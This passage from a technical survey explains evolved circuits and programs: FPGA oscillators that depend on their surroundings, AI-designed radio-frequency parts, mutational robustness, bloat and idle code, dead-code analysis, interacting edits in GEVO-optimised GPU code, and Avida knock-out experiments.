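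Other circuits depended on more than their components. One stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope measuring it, because current had been flowing through the instrument to ground. In this case, a simulation did work when it included the oscilloscope as a resistor, which confirmed the explanation. Some oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. They ran again once Layzell reloaded them, whether the iron was on or off. They didn't run if he set the switches in a different order, perhaps because the original order left a particular electric charge behind.

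The successful oscillators are still less well understood than the radio. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent, and a simulation that included all the expected stray capacitances did not oscillate. Bird and Layzell suspect that the switches are involved, but they could probe them only from outside.

### Trying again on modern chips

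Work of this kind on FPGAs largely stopped soon afterwards. Whitley and colleagues recount that Xilinx discontinued Thompson's chip, and that manufacturers stopped publishing what each configuration bit does and began to encrypt the configuration files. Other researchers have blamed slow tests and the difficulty of evolving larger circuits. The work became practical again after outsiders deciphered the configuration format of the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern chip, and presented it in 2015.

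Whitley and colleagues used 96 of that chip's blocks. Each has 864 configuration bits, so a complete description would be about 46 times as long as Thompson's. They therefore let the search change only which neighbours a block receives signals from, how it uses them and which logical function it computes. In 100 generations, a population of 50 evolved an oscillator that produced the required number of pulses per second. But the pulses came at irregular intervals, and the measured frequency could be off by up to 100 Hz. This may be because the fitness function counted the pulses in one second but did not measure the spacing between them.

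The new circuits were at least as sensitive to their surroundings as Thompson's. On three other chips of the same model, the oscillator produced no output on two and ran at about 30 kHz on the third. At 62°C its frequency rose by several orders of magnitude and then the output stopped, but it recovered when the chip cooled. Whitley and colleagues also wired a simple oscillator by hand and found that its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz across four chips, a spread of nearly 6 per cent. Unclocked timing therefore varies between chips even when a person designs the circuit.

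*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports evolving a tone discriminator on an iCE40, with more than 130 times as many reconfigurations per second as earlier approaches. This confirms that Thompson's original result did not depend on one unusual model of chip, but it doesn't identify how his circuit kept time, because a circuit evolved on a different chip may do so differently.

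*Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* (2024) describes a narrower search, which evolves the logical functions of the nodes in such a circuit on a hobbyist's board. The board's chip can change those functions while it runs, whereas earlier FPGAs needed a new configuration file, which took hours to days to compile. The aim is to improve a form of machine learning that uses a network of logic gates connected in loops.

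### Wireless chips that look like QR codes

The nearest present-day equivalent comes from radio engineering. Wireless chips contain passive parts, pieces of metal whose shape determines how they filter, split or redirect a signal. Engineers usually start from a few textbook shapes and adjust the dimensions. *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (Karahan, Liu and colleagues, December 2024) describes a method that starts from the desired behaviour instead. An evolutionary algorithm generates patterns of metal, and a neural network predicts how each would behave, which is much quicker than a full physical simulation. Wireless Design Online (2025) reports that the method cut weeks of skilled work to hours, and that the designs often performed markedly better than existing ones. The team manufactured a handful of the designs,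 and they worked.

Kaushik Sengupta, who led the research, called the designs unintuitive. The Live Science headline, *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'*, goes further than the evidence. These designs come from a model of known physics, so they don't rely on an undiscovered property of one piece of silicon, and an engineer can calculate how the current flows in any of them. But engineers lack an explanation in familiar terms, such as "this strip acts as a capacitor", that would help them repair or adapt the design.

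Zhou and Sengupta (2026) tried to supply one in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*. They took eight parts that a genetic algorithm had designed for 40 or 80 GHz. Each was a grid of 18 × 18 tiles with metal on about half of them, which makes 324 yes-or-no choices, compared with Thompson's 1,800. They gave each layout as text to the language model Claude Opus 5.5, which had no calculator or other tools, and asked it for an equivalent circuit of capacitors, inductors and similar elements. They also included five random patterns, a straight line and eight hand-drawn loops.

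The model identified which pieces of metal were connected in all 22 layouts. It described one evolved part as a ladder of elements that steps down the impedance, followed by an inductor to ground. Its numerical predictions were less accurate. Zhou and Sengupta measured the error as the distance between predicted and simulated reflection, from 0 (perfect) to 2 (the largest possible). The average error for the evolved parts was 0.30, compared with 0.76 for guessing a standard value of 50 ohms every time. For all five parts intended to work at 40 GHz, its frequency estimates were too high, at 55 to 90 GHz.

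Much of the error was systematic. Multiplying the model's frequencies by 1.19 reduced the average error between 20 and 80 GHz from 0.28 to 0.08, although Zhou and Sengupta chose that factor to fit the same eight parts. They also simulated the model's equivalent circuits exactly as written, which tested the explanations as well as the predictions. Most of the error came from the circuits rather than the model's arithmetic.

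In a second experiment, the model tried to repair seven evolved designs that had missed their specifications. It could change at most 12 tiles in each and request five simulations. All seven designs improved, and five met their specifications. The simulations allowed some trial and error, so the repairs don't prove that the model's diagnosis was right each time. But they suggest that at least some evolved patterns can be usefully described in ordinary engineering terms.

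Other methods besides evolution can produce such layouts. Dreossi, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion*, use a diffusion model, a type of neural network that generates images, to draw two-layer parts on a 64 × 64 grid in seconds. The designs match their targets to within 0.77 decibels on average, as estimated by a second neural network. *K-TRAIL* (2026) cites two more of Sengupta's projects. One uses reinforcement learning to design amplifiers for 30 to 120 GHz, and the other lets the user choose a style between classical and non-intuitive. Whatever the method, the layouts look unfamiliar largely because the search covers a huge range of shapes with no preference for textbook ones.

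### How far the comparison with code holds

Thompson's search and GOA both selected candidates by what they did, not how they were built, so neither favoured designs with separate, nameable parts. Both could also reward a candidate because of a measurement error. The evolved radio scored well because a signal it picked up from elsewhere was counted as an oscillation. Similarly, the edits to bodytrack lowered only its estimated energy use.

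Evolved code also exploits hardware properties that the hardware's designers never meant programs to use. The edits to swaptions saved energy by moving code to addresses that suited the branch predictor, and one CodeGuru winner executed its own data as instructions. A programmer who reads only the assembly will miss such effects, just as someone reading Thompson's wiring diagram could not explain the unwired cells.

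But a processor is a digital machine, built according to rules that Thompson's search didn't have to follow. Its clock gives every gate time to settle, so small differences between transistors don't normally affect the result of an addition. The same bytes with the same inputs therefore give the same output on any working processor of that type, at any temperature within its rated range. Thompson could also copy his 1,800 bits exactly, but the copy did not include the stray capacitances that the circuit seems to have relied on.

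This protection covers a program's results but not its speed or energy use, so an optimisation for either can still depend on a particular machine. Results can also vary if a program reads memory that nothing has written to, or if its parts run in parallel and the outcome depends on which finishes first. Checks like FINCH's can exclude some of these cases.

Evolved code is also much easier to examine than Thompson's circuit. Every instruction is documented, so the program's output can't depend on an unknown physical effect, as the circuit's did. A simulator can reproduce the program exactly, and if its output doesn't depend on timing, a debugger can stop it after any instruction and display every register without changing the result. By contrast, Thompson and Layzell sometimes destroyed the behaviour they were studying just by routing a signal to a pin.

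## Code that does nothing

Many of the instructions in an evolved program may have no effect on its answers. The crossover example near the start produced a program with a useless multiplication at the end, and some of the CodeGuru winners contain a random-number routine that the processor never reaches. Researchers call such code an intron, after the stretches of a gene that cells cut out before using it to make a protein. *Repeated Sequences in Linear Genetic Programming Genomes* (Langdon and Banzhaf, 2023) describes bloated programs in which only a few instructions have any effect. Someone who reads such a program from the top will spend most of their time on introns, without knowing which instructions those are.

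### Random changes that do no harm

Useless code can accumulate only if a program still works with it. Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, measured how much random change ordinary, human-written software tolerates. They define a program's mutational robustness as a fraction:

```
robustness = mutants that compile and pass every test / all mutants tried
```

Their 22 programs ranged from sorting routines of 30 to 40 lines of C to an audio encoder of about 59,000 lines. The team applied the same mutations as GOA (copy, delete and swap) to either source-code statements or assembly instructions, and made at least 200 mutants of each program with each type of mutation. They changed only code that the tests ran, since a change anywhere else would pass automatically, and they counted mutants that compiled to the same code only once. On average, 36.8 per cent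 of the mutants passed every test, and the lowest rate for any program was 21.2 per cent.

A mutant can also pass because the tests are too weak to detect the damage. Software testers usually assume this is the reason. In mutation testing, they plant random faults and treat each undetected fault as a sign of a missing test. *Software Entropy* (2026) likewise takes a high tolerance of small changes to mean that the tests are permissive. Schulte and colleagues compared three groups of programs to find out how much weak tests mattered.

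| Programs | Tests | Mutants that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Four sorting routines | Ten tests that run every statement and every assembly instruction | 26.7% |
| Four programs from a testing collection | 1,608 to 13,494 tests each, refined by several research teams | 29.8% |
| Fourteen production programs | 5 to 360 tests each, which run 38% of the statements on average | 43.7% |

They consider the differences small. But the production programs scored 17 points higher than the sorting routines, so weak tests may well have raised the overall average. One image library tolerated 90.4 per cent of the assembly mutations, but its ten tests ran only 15 per cent of its statements. Seven production programs also have a source-level score of exactly 33.3 per cent, which would be a strange coincidence among random samples. For both reasons, the small programs are better evidence.

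For one of these, bubble sort, Schulte and colleagues examined 35 passing mutants by hand and judged that all of them sorted correctly. Twelve printed different spacing between the numbers, which the task did not specify. Ten changed internal values that did not affect the result, and six did redundant work. A reasonable estimate is thus that about a quarter of random changes to a small, thoroughly tested program leave it working correctly.

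Changes to code that a program needs can also be harmless. Quicksort splits a list in two and sorts each part by calling itself. The program needs both calls, but swapping them leaves the output the same. A mutant that passes the tests may also behave differently in ways the tests don't check. The team planted five bugs that the existing tests could not detect in each of 11 programs, then generated 5,000 passing mutants of each program. Between them, some of the mutants happened to fix 12 of the 55 bugs.

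Harmless edits can also pile up. The team started from an insertion sort of fewer than 200 assembly lines, applied one random edit after another, and discarded every version that failed a test. This produced programs that were 250 edits away from the original and still sorted correctly. A reader who compared one of these with the original could find many differences and no reason for any of them.

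### Effective fitness

Tolerance explains how idle code can stay in a program, but not why there should be more and more of it. Nordin and Banzhaf, in *Complexity Compression and Evolution*, propose that idle code protects a program's descendants from crossover. Replacing instructions that matter usually makes a program worse, while replacing idle ones does no harm. The more idle instructions a program has, the more likely crossover is to hit one of those. They express this as an equation for the share of the population that a program's copies will occupy in the next generation:

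```
next share ≈ present share × (f / average f) × (1 − p_c × (C_e / C_a) × p_d)
```

Here f is the program's fitness, where higher is better, so f divided by the average gives the effect of selection. The last bracket gives the proportion of copies that escape damage. In it, p_c is the probability that a copy undergoes crossover, C_a is the program's total length, C_e is the length of the part that affects its output, and p_d is the probability that crossover in that part makes the program worse. The estimate is slightly low, because crossover between other programs may produce the same program by chance.

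Suppose that p_c is 0.7, p_d is 0.8, and two programs contain the same ten effective instructions. One has nothing else, and the other also has 30 idle instructions:

```
total length 10:   1 − 0.7 × (10/10) × 0.8 = 0.44
total length 40:   1 − 0.7 × (10/40) × 0.8 = 0.86
```

The programs give identical answers and have the same fitness, but the longer one passes on nearly twice as many intact copies. If nothing else changed, the ratio of long programs to short ones would grow more than 28-fold in five generations.

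Nordin and Banzhaf multiply a program's fitness by this bracket and call the result its effective fitness. A search that follows effective fitness can favour the less fit of two programs. A program with a fitness of 10 and no idle code has an effective fitness of 4.4, while one with a fitness of 6 and 30 idle instructions out of 40 has an effective fitness of 5.16.

Under the same equation, a program benefits from shortening the code that affects its output. The bracket is 0.72 if 20 of its 40 instructions matter and 0.86 if only 10 do. A program may therefore gain descendants by losing a block of code that contributed a little to its fitness. This suggests that an evolved program could have a small core of working code and a growing amount of idle code. Such a program would be easier to explain than its length implies, as long as someone can identify the core.

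Nordin and Banzhaf observed this pattern in a population of 2,000 programs evolving to reproduce a polynomial from ten examples. They estimated a program's effective length by replacing each instruction in turn with one that does nothing, and counting how many replacements changed any of the ten answers. After the first few generations, the average effective length fell and stayed low, while the total length began to grow exponentially. Crossover harmed fewer programs as the proportion of idle code increased. When they subtracted a penalty for length from the fitness, the idle code disappeared after some generations, but the search no longer found the best solution.

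### Other explanations of bloat

If introns spread because they protect against crossover, a less destructive crossover should leave fewer of them. *Evolvability in Evolutionary* describes sticky crossover, which exchanges stretches of instructions only if they have the same position and length in both parents. The resulting programs contained less intron code, as the protection theory predicts. But exchanging stretches of equal length can't make a program longer, so the method would limit bloat even if the theory were wrong.

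*GP & Bloat*, a set of university lecture slides, describes removal bias, one explanation for why evolved programs grow. Crossover leaves a program's fitness unchanged only if the piece it removes lies entirely within idle code, but the piece it inserts can be any size. If the idle stretch has five instructions, a harmless exchange can remove at most five but might insert 20. As a result, the unharmed children are longer than their parents on average. According to the slides, idle code may also spread because it is next to useful code and is copied with it.

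*GP & Bloat* (2010), an older version of the slides, adds an explanation that doesn't depend on protection. Many more long programs than short ones produce a given behaviour. If 20 different instructions would do nothing when added to the end of a program, there are 20 equivalent programs that are one instruction longer and 400 that are two longer. A search that moves randomly among equally good programs will therefore mostly find longer ones.

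The programs in the insertion-sort experiment grew without crossover, so protection against crossover can't be the only cause of growth. They may still have gained protection against mutation, because their robustness also increased. But when Schulte and colleagues rejected every version longer than the original, robustness still rose slightly, so a program can become more tolerant of change without getting longer.

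Another theory of bloat, called crossover bias, applies to programs in the form of trees. Exchanging branches leaves the average size of the programs unchanged but produces many very small ones. These are usually too simple to score well, so selection discards them and the average size of the survivors rises. Silva, Vanneschi and Dignum (2011), in *Operator equalisation for bloat free genetic programming*, tested a remedy inspired by this theory, which controls how many programs of each size the population may contain. They report that it practically eliminated bloat. However, controlling sizes directly should restrain growth whatever the cause, so this result is only weak evidence for the theory.

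These explanations are compatible, and several probably apply at once. Introns may also help the search, as Maliukov and colleagues suspected of their unused random-number routine. One of four hypotheses examined in *An Analysis of the Influence of Noneffective Instructions in Linear Genetic Programming* (2022) is that idle instructions act as a memory that stores evolved code for later use. If so, removing introns during the search could slow it down, though removing them from the finished program has no such drawback.

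### Working backwards from the answer

For simple programs, a short procedure can find much of the idle code. Take this program, which receives x in register r0 and leaves its answer there:

```
1:  r2 = r0 × r0
2:  r1 = r2 + 5
3:  r3 = r1 − r0
4:  r1 = r0 + 1
5:  r0 = r2 × r1
```

The procedure works backward from the end of the program with a list of the registers whose values are still needed. At first the list contains only r0. If an instruction writes to a register on the list, the procedure keeps the instruction, takes that register off the list, and then adds the registers that the instruction reads.

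| Line | Writes to | Needed afterwards | Decision | Needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | r0 | r0 | keep | r1, r2 |
| 4 | r1 | r1, r2 | keep | r0, r2 |
| 3 | r3 | r0, r2 | drop | r0, r2 |
| 2 | r1 | r0, r2 | drop | r0, r2 |
| 1 | r2 | r0, r2 | keep | r0 |

Lines 1, 4 and 5 remain, and they compute x²(x + 1). The procedure works backwards because whether an instruction matters depends on what later lines do with its result. Line 2 has no effect on the output even though line 3 uses its result, because nothing uses the result of line 3, and line 4 overwrites r1 before line 5 reads it. Idle instructions of this kind are called structural introns.

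A single pass can find the dead code in a program without jumps, in time proportional to the program's length. Compilers remove dead code in a similar way. If the program has loops or jumps, the analysis has to follow every possible path and go round each loop until its results stop changing. Machine code can also write to a memory address that it calculates while running. Unless the analysis can prove that nothing reads that address later, it has to keep the instruction that writes to it.

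### Idle code that looks useful

The backward pass checks whether a later instruction uses a result, but not whether the result makes any difference. It would keep all five lines of this version:

```
1:  r2 = r0 × r0
2:  r3 = r0 − r0
3:  r1 = r0 + 1
4:  r1 = r1 + r3
5:  r0 = r2 × r1
```

Line 2 always produces zero, so line 4 adds nothing and the program still computes x²(x + 1). Lines 2 and 4 form a semantic intron, code that feeds into the answer without changing it. Here the zero is obvious, but in a long program it could come from a dozen scattered instructions.

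One way to find such code is to delete an instruction, run the tests again, and restore the instruction if any answer changes. Deleting line 4 changes nothing, and the backward pass can then remove line 2. But this method misses instructions that cancel each other. In Nordin and Banzhaf's example, a = a + 1 is followed by a = a − 1, and deleting either one alone alters the result. A program of 200 instructions has 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three, so trying every combination soon takes too long. Delta debugging, which GOA used, reduces the work by testing groups of edits. In a case described in the next section, a clean-up reduced 1,394 edits to 17. No procedure can find all the idle code in every program, because it would have to decide whether any two programs are equivalent, which has no general solution.

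Deletion by trial also depends on the tests. Nordin and Banzhaf describe a program meant to compute x² and tested on x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. It returns x² if x is less than 4 and zero otherwise. The tests never run the second branch, so it counts as an intron, although it determines the answer for every x of 4 or more. In this case, removing the condition and the second branch corrects the program. But if that branch had handled a rare input correctly, the program would still have passed the tests without it.

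### Effects that fade before the output

An instruction can also change intermediate values without changing the final answer, because the change disappears in later steps. Langdon calls this failed disruption propagation. Most calculations lose information. For example, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both give 8, so any step that receives only the sum will do the same thing in either case.

Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, measured the effect in ten evolved programs for calculating the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on). Each program was a tree in which each operation combined the results of the two branches below it, and the top operation gave the answer. Langdon ran each search for 1,000 generations with no size limit to get very large trees. The ten he chose had between 771 and 131,159 points, where a point is an operation, a constant or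 an input. Five calculated all 20 test numbers correctly.

He then replaced the value at one point with a random 32-bit number and recalculated the answer. He did this for every point in every tree on each of the 20 tests, a total of 9,743,720 trials. The answer stayed the same in 99.7 per cent of them. Adding 1 to the value instead of replacing it gave very similar results.

The proportion of disturbances that still had an effect fell exponentially on the way up the tree, at rates between e^(−depth/3) and e^(−depth/5), which means it halved every two to three and a half levels. In most of the trees, more than 99 per cent of the 1s that changed an answer had been added within eight levels of the top.

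Langdon found that, of the added 1s that stopped at the same place on all 20 tests, a fifth stopped at a multiplication by zero. The rest stopped at a function that looks up one of the program's earlier answers, nearly always because the function was returning a default value. It returns this value when the requested position doesn't exist, so changing one invalid position to another doesn't change the result.

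The backward pass would not shorten these trees, because every point feeds into the one above it. Yet in the largest tree, adding 1 to the value at a point changed the program's answers for only about 170 of the 131,159 points. Some of the other points may still be necessary. For example, if a multiplication by zero makes a large branch irrelevant, the program may still need whatever produces the zero. Langdon also disturbed only one point at a time, so the experiment didn't test the effect of changing several together.

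The trees are an extreme case, because Langdon deliberately let them bloat, but the effects of a change can also fade in calculations that nobody evolved. In *Deep Genetic Programming Trees are Robust*, Langdon generated random polynomials with 12,500 and 750,000 additions and multiplications. Changes deep inside them seldom affected any of 1,501 tests, because the computer rounds the result of each step, which can erase small differences.

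The effect was much weaker in a human-written program. In *Deep Mutations have Little Impact*, Langdon mutated the image-processing program vips, one of the eight on which Schulte's team had tested GOA. More than 53 per cent of the mutants compiled and produced identical output, but fading accounted for only about 10 per cent overall. Even so, excluding errors that the program detected itself, almost no change more than 30 nested function calls deep affected the output. Langdon concludes that automatic methods relying on tests will have difficulty with deeply nested code.

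A test can also miss a change for reasons other than the change's distance from the output. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) initially used distance to explain why some of its tests had missed faults, but dropped this explanation after comparing two cases with the same distance. It now attributes the misses to tests whose expected answer shifts along with the fault. It also found that a fault in one piece of code can go unnoticed because a redundant copy still does the job. Either copy would then look useless to someone who deleted one instruction at a time, even though the program needs at least one of them.

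## Changes that work only together

Removing idle code shortens an evolved program, but the remaining code can still be hard to explain. A functional decomposition explains a program by what each part does, so it works best when a reader can describe one part's contribution without mentioning the others. Geneticists call it epistasis when the effect of one gene depends on another. In evolved code, epistasis means that the effect of an edit or an instruction depends on which others are present.

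### Measuring an interaction

For running time, epistasis between two edits is the time they save together minus the sum of what each saves alone:

```
gain(A) = time of the original − time with edit A
epistasis(A, B) = gain(A and B) − gain(A) − gain(B)
```

Suppose a program takes 100 milliseconds, edit A alone saves 4 and edit B alone saves 3. These invented cases show what can happen when a program has both edits:

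| Time with both | Joint gain | Epistasis | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 ms | 7 ms | 0 | A and B speed up unrelated code |
| 96 ms | 4 ms | −3 ms | A skips a loop that B makes faster |
| 85 ms | 15 ms | +8 ms | A keeps a value in a register, so B can remove more of the memory traffic |

In the last case, how much of the 15 milliseconds is due to A depends on which change is applied first. Applying A first saves 4 milliseconds, and adding B saves another 11. Applying B first saves 3, and adding A saves another 12. If B crashes the program without A, then B depends on A, and the formula has no value because a program that gives no answer has no useful running time.

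### A gene-alignment program

In *Understanding the Power of Evolutionary Computation for GPU Code Optimization*, Liou, Awan and colleagues (2022) looked for such interactions in programs produced by GEVO, the search that edits LLVM-IR code for graphics processors. They studied ADEPT, which aligns pieces of DNA or protein. To compare ATGCT with AGCT, for example, ADEPT might award 2 points for each matching letter, and take away 2 for a mismatch and 1 for a gap. The best alignment skips the first T and scores 4 × 2 − 1 = 7. ADEPT finds it by filling in a table of scores, in which each cell depends on the cells to its left, above it, and diagonally up and to the left.

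An expert had already tuned ADEPT by hand. The tuned version, ADEPT-V1, ran 20 to 30 times as fast as the original, ADEPT-V0. It had 623 lines of source code, which compiled to 1,707 LLVM-IR instructions.

GEVO could copy, delete, move, replace or swap these instructions, or change the values an instruction uses. It had a population of 256 programs and carried the best four into each new generation. The probability of crossover was 80 per cent, and each program had a 30 per cent chance of a mutation in each generation. Fitness was the average running time on 30,000 pairs of DNA sequences, and GEVO discarded any program that gave a wrong answer. The team kept another 4.6 million pairs to check the final result, and required every answer to be correct.

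Each search lasted seven days, or about 300 generations. The evolved programs ran 1.28 times as fast as ADEPT-V1 on the NVIDIA P100, 1.31 times as fast on the 1080 Ti and 1.17 times as fast on the V100. Results varied from run to run, with ten searches on the P100 producing speed-ups from 1.10 to 1.33 times and an average of 1.20.

### From 1,394 edits to twelve

The program that Liou and colleagues analysed, from a P100 search, contained 1,394 edits to a program of 1,707 instructions. That is nearly one edit per instruction, yet it still aligned DNA correctly. They had a complete list of the edits because, as *GEVO* explains, the search stores every candidate both as code and as the set of edits that produced it.

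The first algorithm removes weak edits. It removes each edit in turn, keeping all the others it has not yet discarded, and measures the running time. If the program slows down by less than 1 per cent, the algorithm discards the edit. Testing each edit alongside the others helps keep those that do nothing alone but make a later improvement possible. If two edits have the same effect, the algorithm discards whichever it tests first, because the other still provides the benefit. This step reduced the list from 1,394 edits to 17, while the improvement fell only from 28.9 to 28 per cent.

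The second algorithm separates independent edits from interacting ones. It applies each of the 17 to the original program by itself, then removes the same edit from the full set. If the program fails in either test, the edit is not independent. Otherwise, the algorithm checks whether

```
gain(edit alone) ≈ gain(whole set) − gain(whole set without the edit)
```

This tests whether the epistasis, as defined above, between one edit and all the others together is close to zero. The match need only be approximate because running times vary slightly between measurements. If an edit passes, the algorithm removes it from the set and moves on to the next.

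Five edits were independent and together contributed 7 per cent. The other twelve contributed 17 per cent. These figures add up to less than the total of 28 per cent, probably because they are reductions in running time while the total is an increase in speed. Cutting the time by 7 per cent and then by 17 per cent leaves 0.93 × 0.83 = 0.77 of it, which makes the program about 1.30 times as fast.

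An edit that fails the second test interacts with others, but the test doesn't show which ones. Liou and colleagues therefore tested every possible subset of the twelve. They found two important clusters that did not depend on each other: edits 5, 6, 8 and 10, which supplied 88 per cent of the twelve edits' contribution, and edits 0 and 11.

### Four edits and one idea

The larger cluster changes how parallel copies of the program, called threads, pass scores to each other. Each thread fills in one column of the table, so it needs scores from the thread to its left. Threads run in groups of 32, and within a group, a thread can read its left neighbour's register, which is very fast. The first thread in a group has to use shared memory, which is slower, because its left neighbour belongs to another group.

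ADEPT-V1 used two arrays in shared memory. In the early part of the calculation, the last thread of each group left its scores in an array with one entry per group, where the first thread of the next group picked them up. All the other threads used registers. In the later part, threads exchanged scores through a second array, which had one entry per thread. The four edits changed the conditions that decided which method to use:

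| Edit | Original condition | Evolved condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Later part of the calculation | Thread number below a limit | Threads write to the per-thread array from the start |
| 8 | Later part of the calculation | A check that has already succeeded | Threads always read the first score from that array |
| 10 | Later part of the calculation | The same check | Threads always read the second score from that array |
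| 5 | Last thread in the group | First thread in the group | A different thread writes to the per-group array |

The code shows why most of these edits fail alone. With edit 8 or 10 but not 6, threads read from an array before anything has filled it. With edit 5 alone, the first thread of the next group receives scores from the wrong column. Adding edits 6 and 8 isn't enough to repair this, because the second score still travels through the per-group array. Edit 5 becomes harmless only when edits 8 and 10 are both present, because then nothing reads that array.

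Only six of the 16 subsets of these four edits therefore give a working program, including the subset with no edits. If the edits arrive one at a time and every intermediate program has to work, edit 6 must come first and edit 5 last, which permits only two of the 24 orders. GEVO followed one of them. It found edit 6 first, edit 8 in generation 47, edit 10 in generation 213 and edit 5 in generation 221. Between finding edits 8 and 10, it went through 166 generations of 256 programs each.

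Together, the four edits improved performance by 15 per cent, and by a similar amount on the V100, even though they replace fast registers with slower memory. Liou and colleagues suggest that the registers had never provided much benefit. All the threads in a group execute the same instruction at the same time. When one thread has to read shared memory and the other 31 can use registers, the whole group goes through both branches of the code, and the 31 threads wait for the slower one. Sending everything through shared memory removes the second branch.

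Together, the edits in this cluster make the program use its later method of exchanging scores from the beginning. Edit 8 has no such simple description by itself, because its effect depends on whether edit 6 is present. Code whose edits interact may therefore still divide into parts with separate functions, but those parts may be groups of edits scattered through the code. Finding this group took an exhaustive search, and Liou and colleagues then traced each LLVM-IR edit back to the source code by hand. They had modified the compiler and GEVO beforehand to record the source location of each change.

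Edit 5 shows that the search was not guided by any such idea. After the other three edits, a programmer would delete the code that writes to the per-group array. GEVO changed only which thread does the writing, but this made the program as fast as deleting the code would have. Liou and colleagues suspect that the new pattern of memory access lets the processor do other work while it waits.

Other runs found different amounts of the same design. The best run expanded the pair of edits 0 and 11 into a second four-edit cluster, similar to the first. The worst run found edits 6 and 10 but missed 8 and 5. Its program would have read one score from shared memory throughout and the other by the original mixture of methods. The two scores would have been treated differently only because the search had not found the other edit, but a reader might look for a purpose behind the difference.

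Liou and colleagues could not explain some edits. One duplicates an instruction that writes to a region of memory that no later code reads. The extra write should slow the program slightly, but on the P100 it made the program 1 per cent faster. They know exactly what the instruction does, but not why the processor runs the program faster with a second copy. They suggest that a programmer may prefer to remove such an edit or design new tests for it.

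### Testing every combination

Testing every subset was feasible because only twelve edits were left. Each edit can be present or absent, so twelve edits have 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, while 20 have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. If each test took ten seconds, testing every subset would take about 11 hours for twelve edits and about four months for 20. For the original 1,394 edits, the number of subsets has 420 digits. Liou and colleagues say the method won't scale much beyond roughly 20 edits.

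Testing only pairs would take far fewer tests, since twelve edits have just 66 pairs. But every pair that includes edit 5 fails, because edit 5 needs three others. Pairwise tests could show that edit 5 depends on other edits, but not which ones. An analyst can save time by ruling out every subset that lacks a known requirement, but has to discover those requirements first.

The clean-up that makes the exhaustive search possible can also remove part of the improvement. In *Evolving to find optimizations humans miss*, Liou, Awan and colleagues (2024) extended the study to oxDNA, a program that simulates DNA molecules. GEVO made it 17.8 per cent faster with 489 edits. Removing every edit that contributed less than 1 per cent left only eight, but the improvement fell to 8 per cent. A threshold of 0.5 per cent preserved an improvement of 14.3 per cent but left 101 edits, far too many to test in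 every combination. Finding interactions between edits reliably is an unsolved problem, according to the paper.

### Programs without important interactions

Most of the programs in these studies did not have this difficulty. The 2022 study found no interactions that mattered for performance in either ADEPT-V0 or SIMCoV, a simulation of the coronavirus spreading through a lung. In ADEPT-V0, removing one small region of code made the program more than 30 times as fast. In the original, every thread set the same area of memory to its starting value, and the threads kept blocking one another. The human expert had removed the same code when writing ADEPT-V1.

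The 2024 study reports no important interactions in oxDNA either, though this is weaker evidence if the test covered only the eight edits above the 1 per cent threshold. More than half of the weak edits, 268 of 489, changed NVIDIA's mathematical functions, mostly sine and cosine. There were so many of these because the compiler inserts a separate copy of a function wherever a program uses it, and oxDNA uses sine in 32 places and cosine in 23. GEVO had to improve each copy separately, and did so in different ways.

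Most of these edits affected code that runs only for angles above 105,615, where ordinary rounding makes the answer inaccurate. oxDNA never passes sine an angle that large, so the extra code was unnecessary there. It does pass some to cosine, which probably explains why ten of the cosine copies had no edits. Disabling the extra code in sine by hand made oxDNA 4.7 per cent faster. Hundreds of edits can therefore be easier to explain than four if they all do the same thing in different places.

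It isn't clear why ADEPT-V1 was different. Liou and colleagues suggest that hand-tuned code may tolerate mutations better, which would give a search more ways to reach a combination of edits. Programming languages also encourage people to keep parts of a program separate, which might limit epistasis, whereas LLVM-IR allows changes that cut across those parts. Both ideas are plausible, but one program with strong interactions and three without are too few to test them. In earlier work on automatic bug repair, successful changes usually consisted of only one or two edits.

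### Knocking out instructions in Avida

GEVO's edits interact within a program that people designed, but the interactions can be more tangled in programs that evolved most of their working code. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) studied such programs in Avida, a simulated world of self-copying programs similar to Tierra. The experiment started with a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but do no other calculation. Programs got extra processing time if they evolved any of nine logical functions. The simplest multiplied their processing time by 2 and the hardest, EQU, by 32. EQU compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree.

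The only logical instruction available was nand, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU needs at least five nand operations, plus instructions to move the data. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations.

Lenski and colleagues took the first program in one population that could perform EQU and replaced each of its 60 instructions, one at a time, with an instruction that does nothing. This is called a knock-out, after the experiments in which biologists disable a gene. Thirty-five of the replacements destroyed EQU. Of those 35 instructions, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions and three for copying the program. In a diagram with a separate box for each function, most of the EQU instructions would therefore belong in more than one box.

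The program's history explains much of the overlap. Because simpler functions were rewarded, useful pieces of code already existed, and EQU evolved by reusing them. All but one of the newly evolved instructions that EQU needed had appeared before any program performed EQU. In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that completed EQU also destroyed at least one function that the parent could perform.

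Across the 23 populations, the knock-outs identified between 17 and 43 necessary instructions, with a median of 28. The count of 17 seems too low, because the shortest program that Lenski and colleagues could write for EQU had 19 instructions. They found that the evolved program contained some redundant code, which tests of one instruction at a time can miss, so they treat their counts as minimum estimates. Thompson had similar trouble when he clamped some cells of his circuit one at a time.

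Epistasis can make a harmful change useful. In the population the researchers examined most closely, the mutation just before the one that produced EQU destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. When they reversed this harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. Three of the 23 populations depended on a harmful mutation of this kind. GEVO is less able to evolve programs this way because it discards any program that fails a test, whereas the damaged Avida program could still reproduce.

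### Why separate parts are rare

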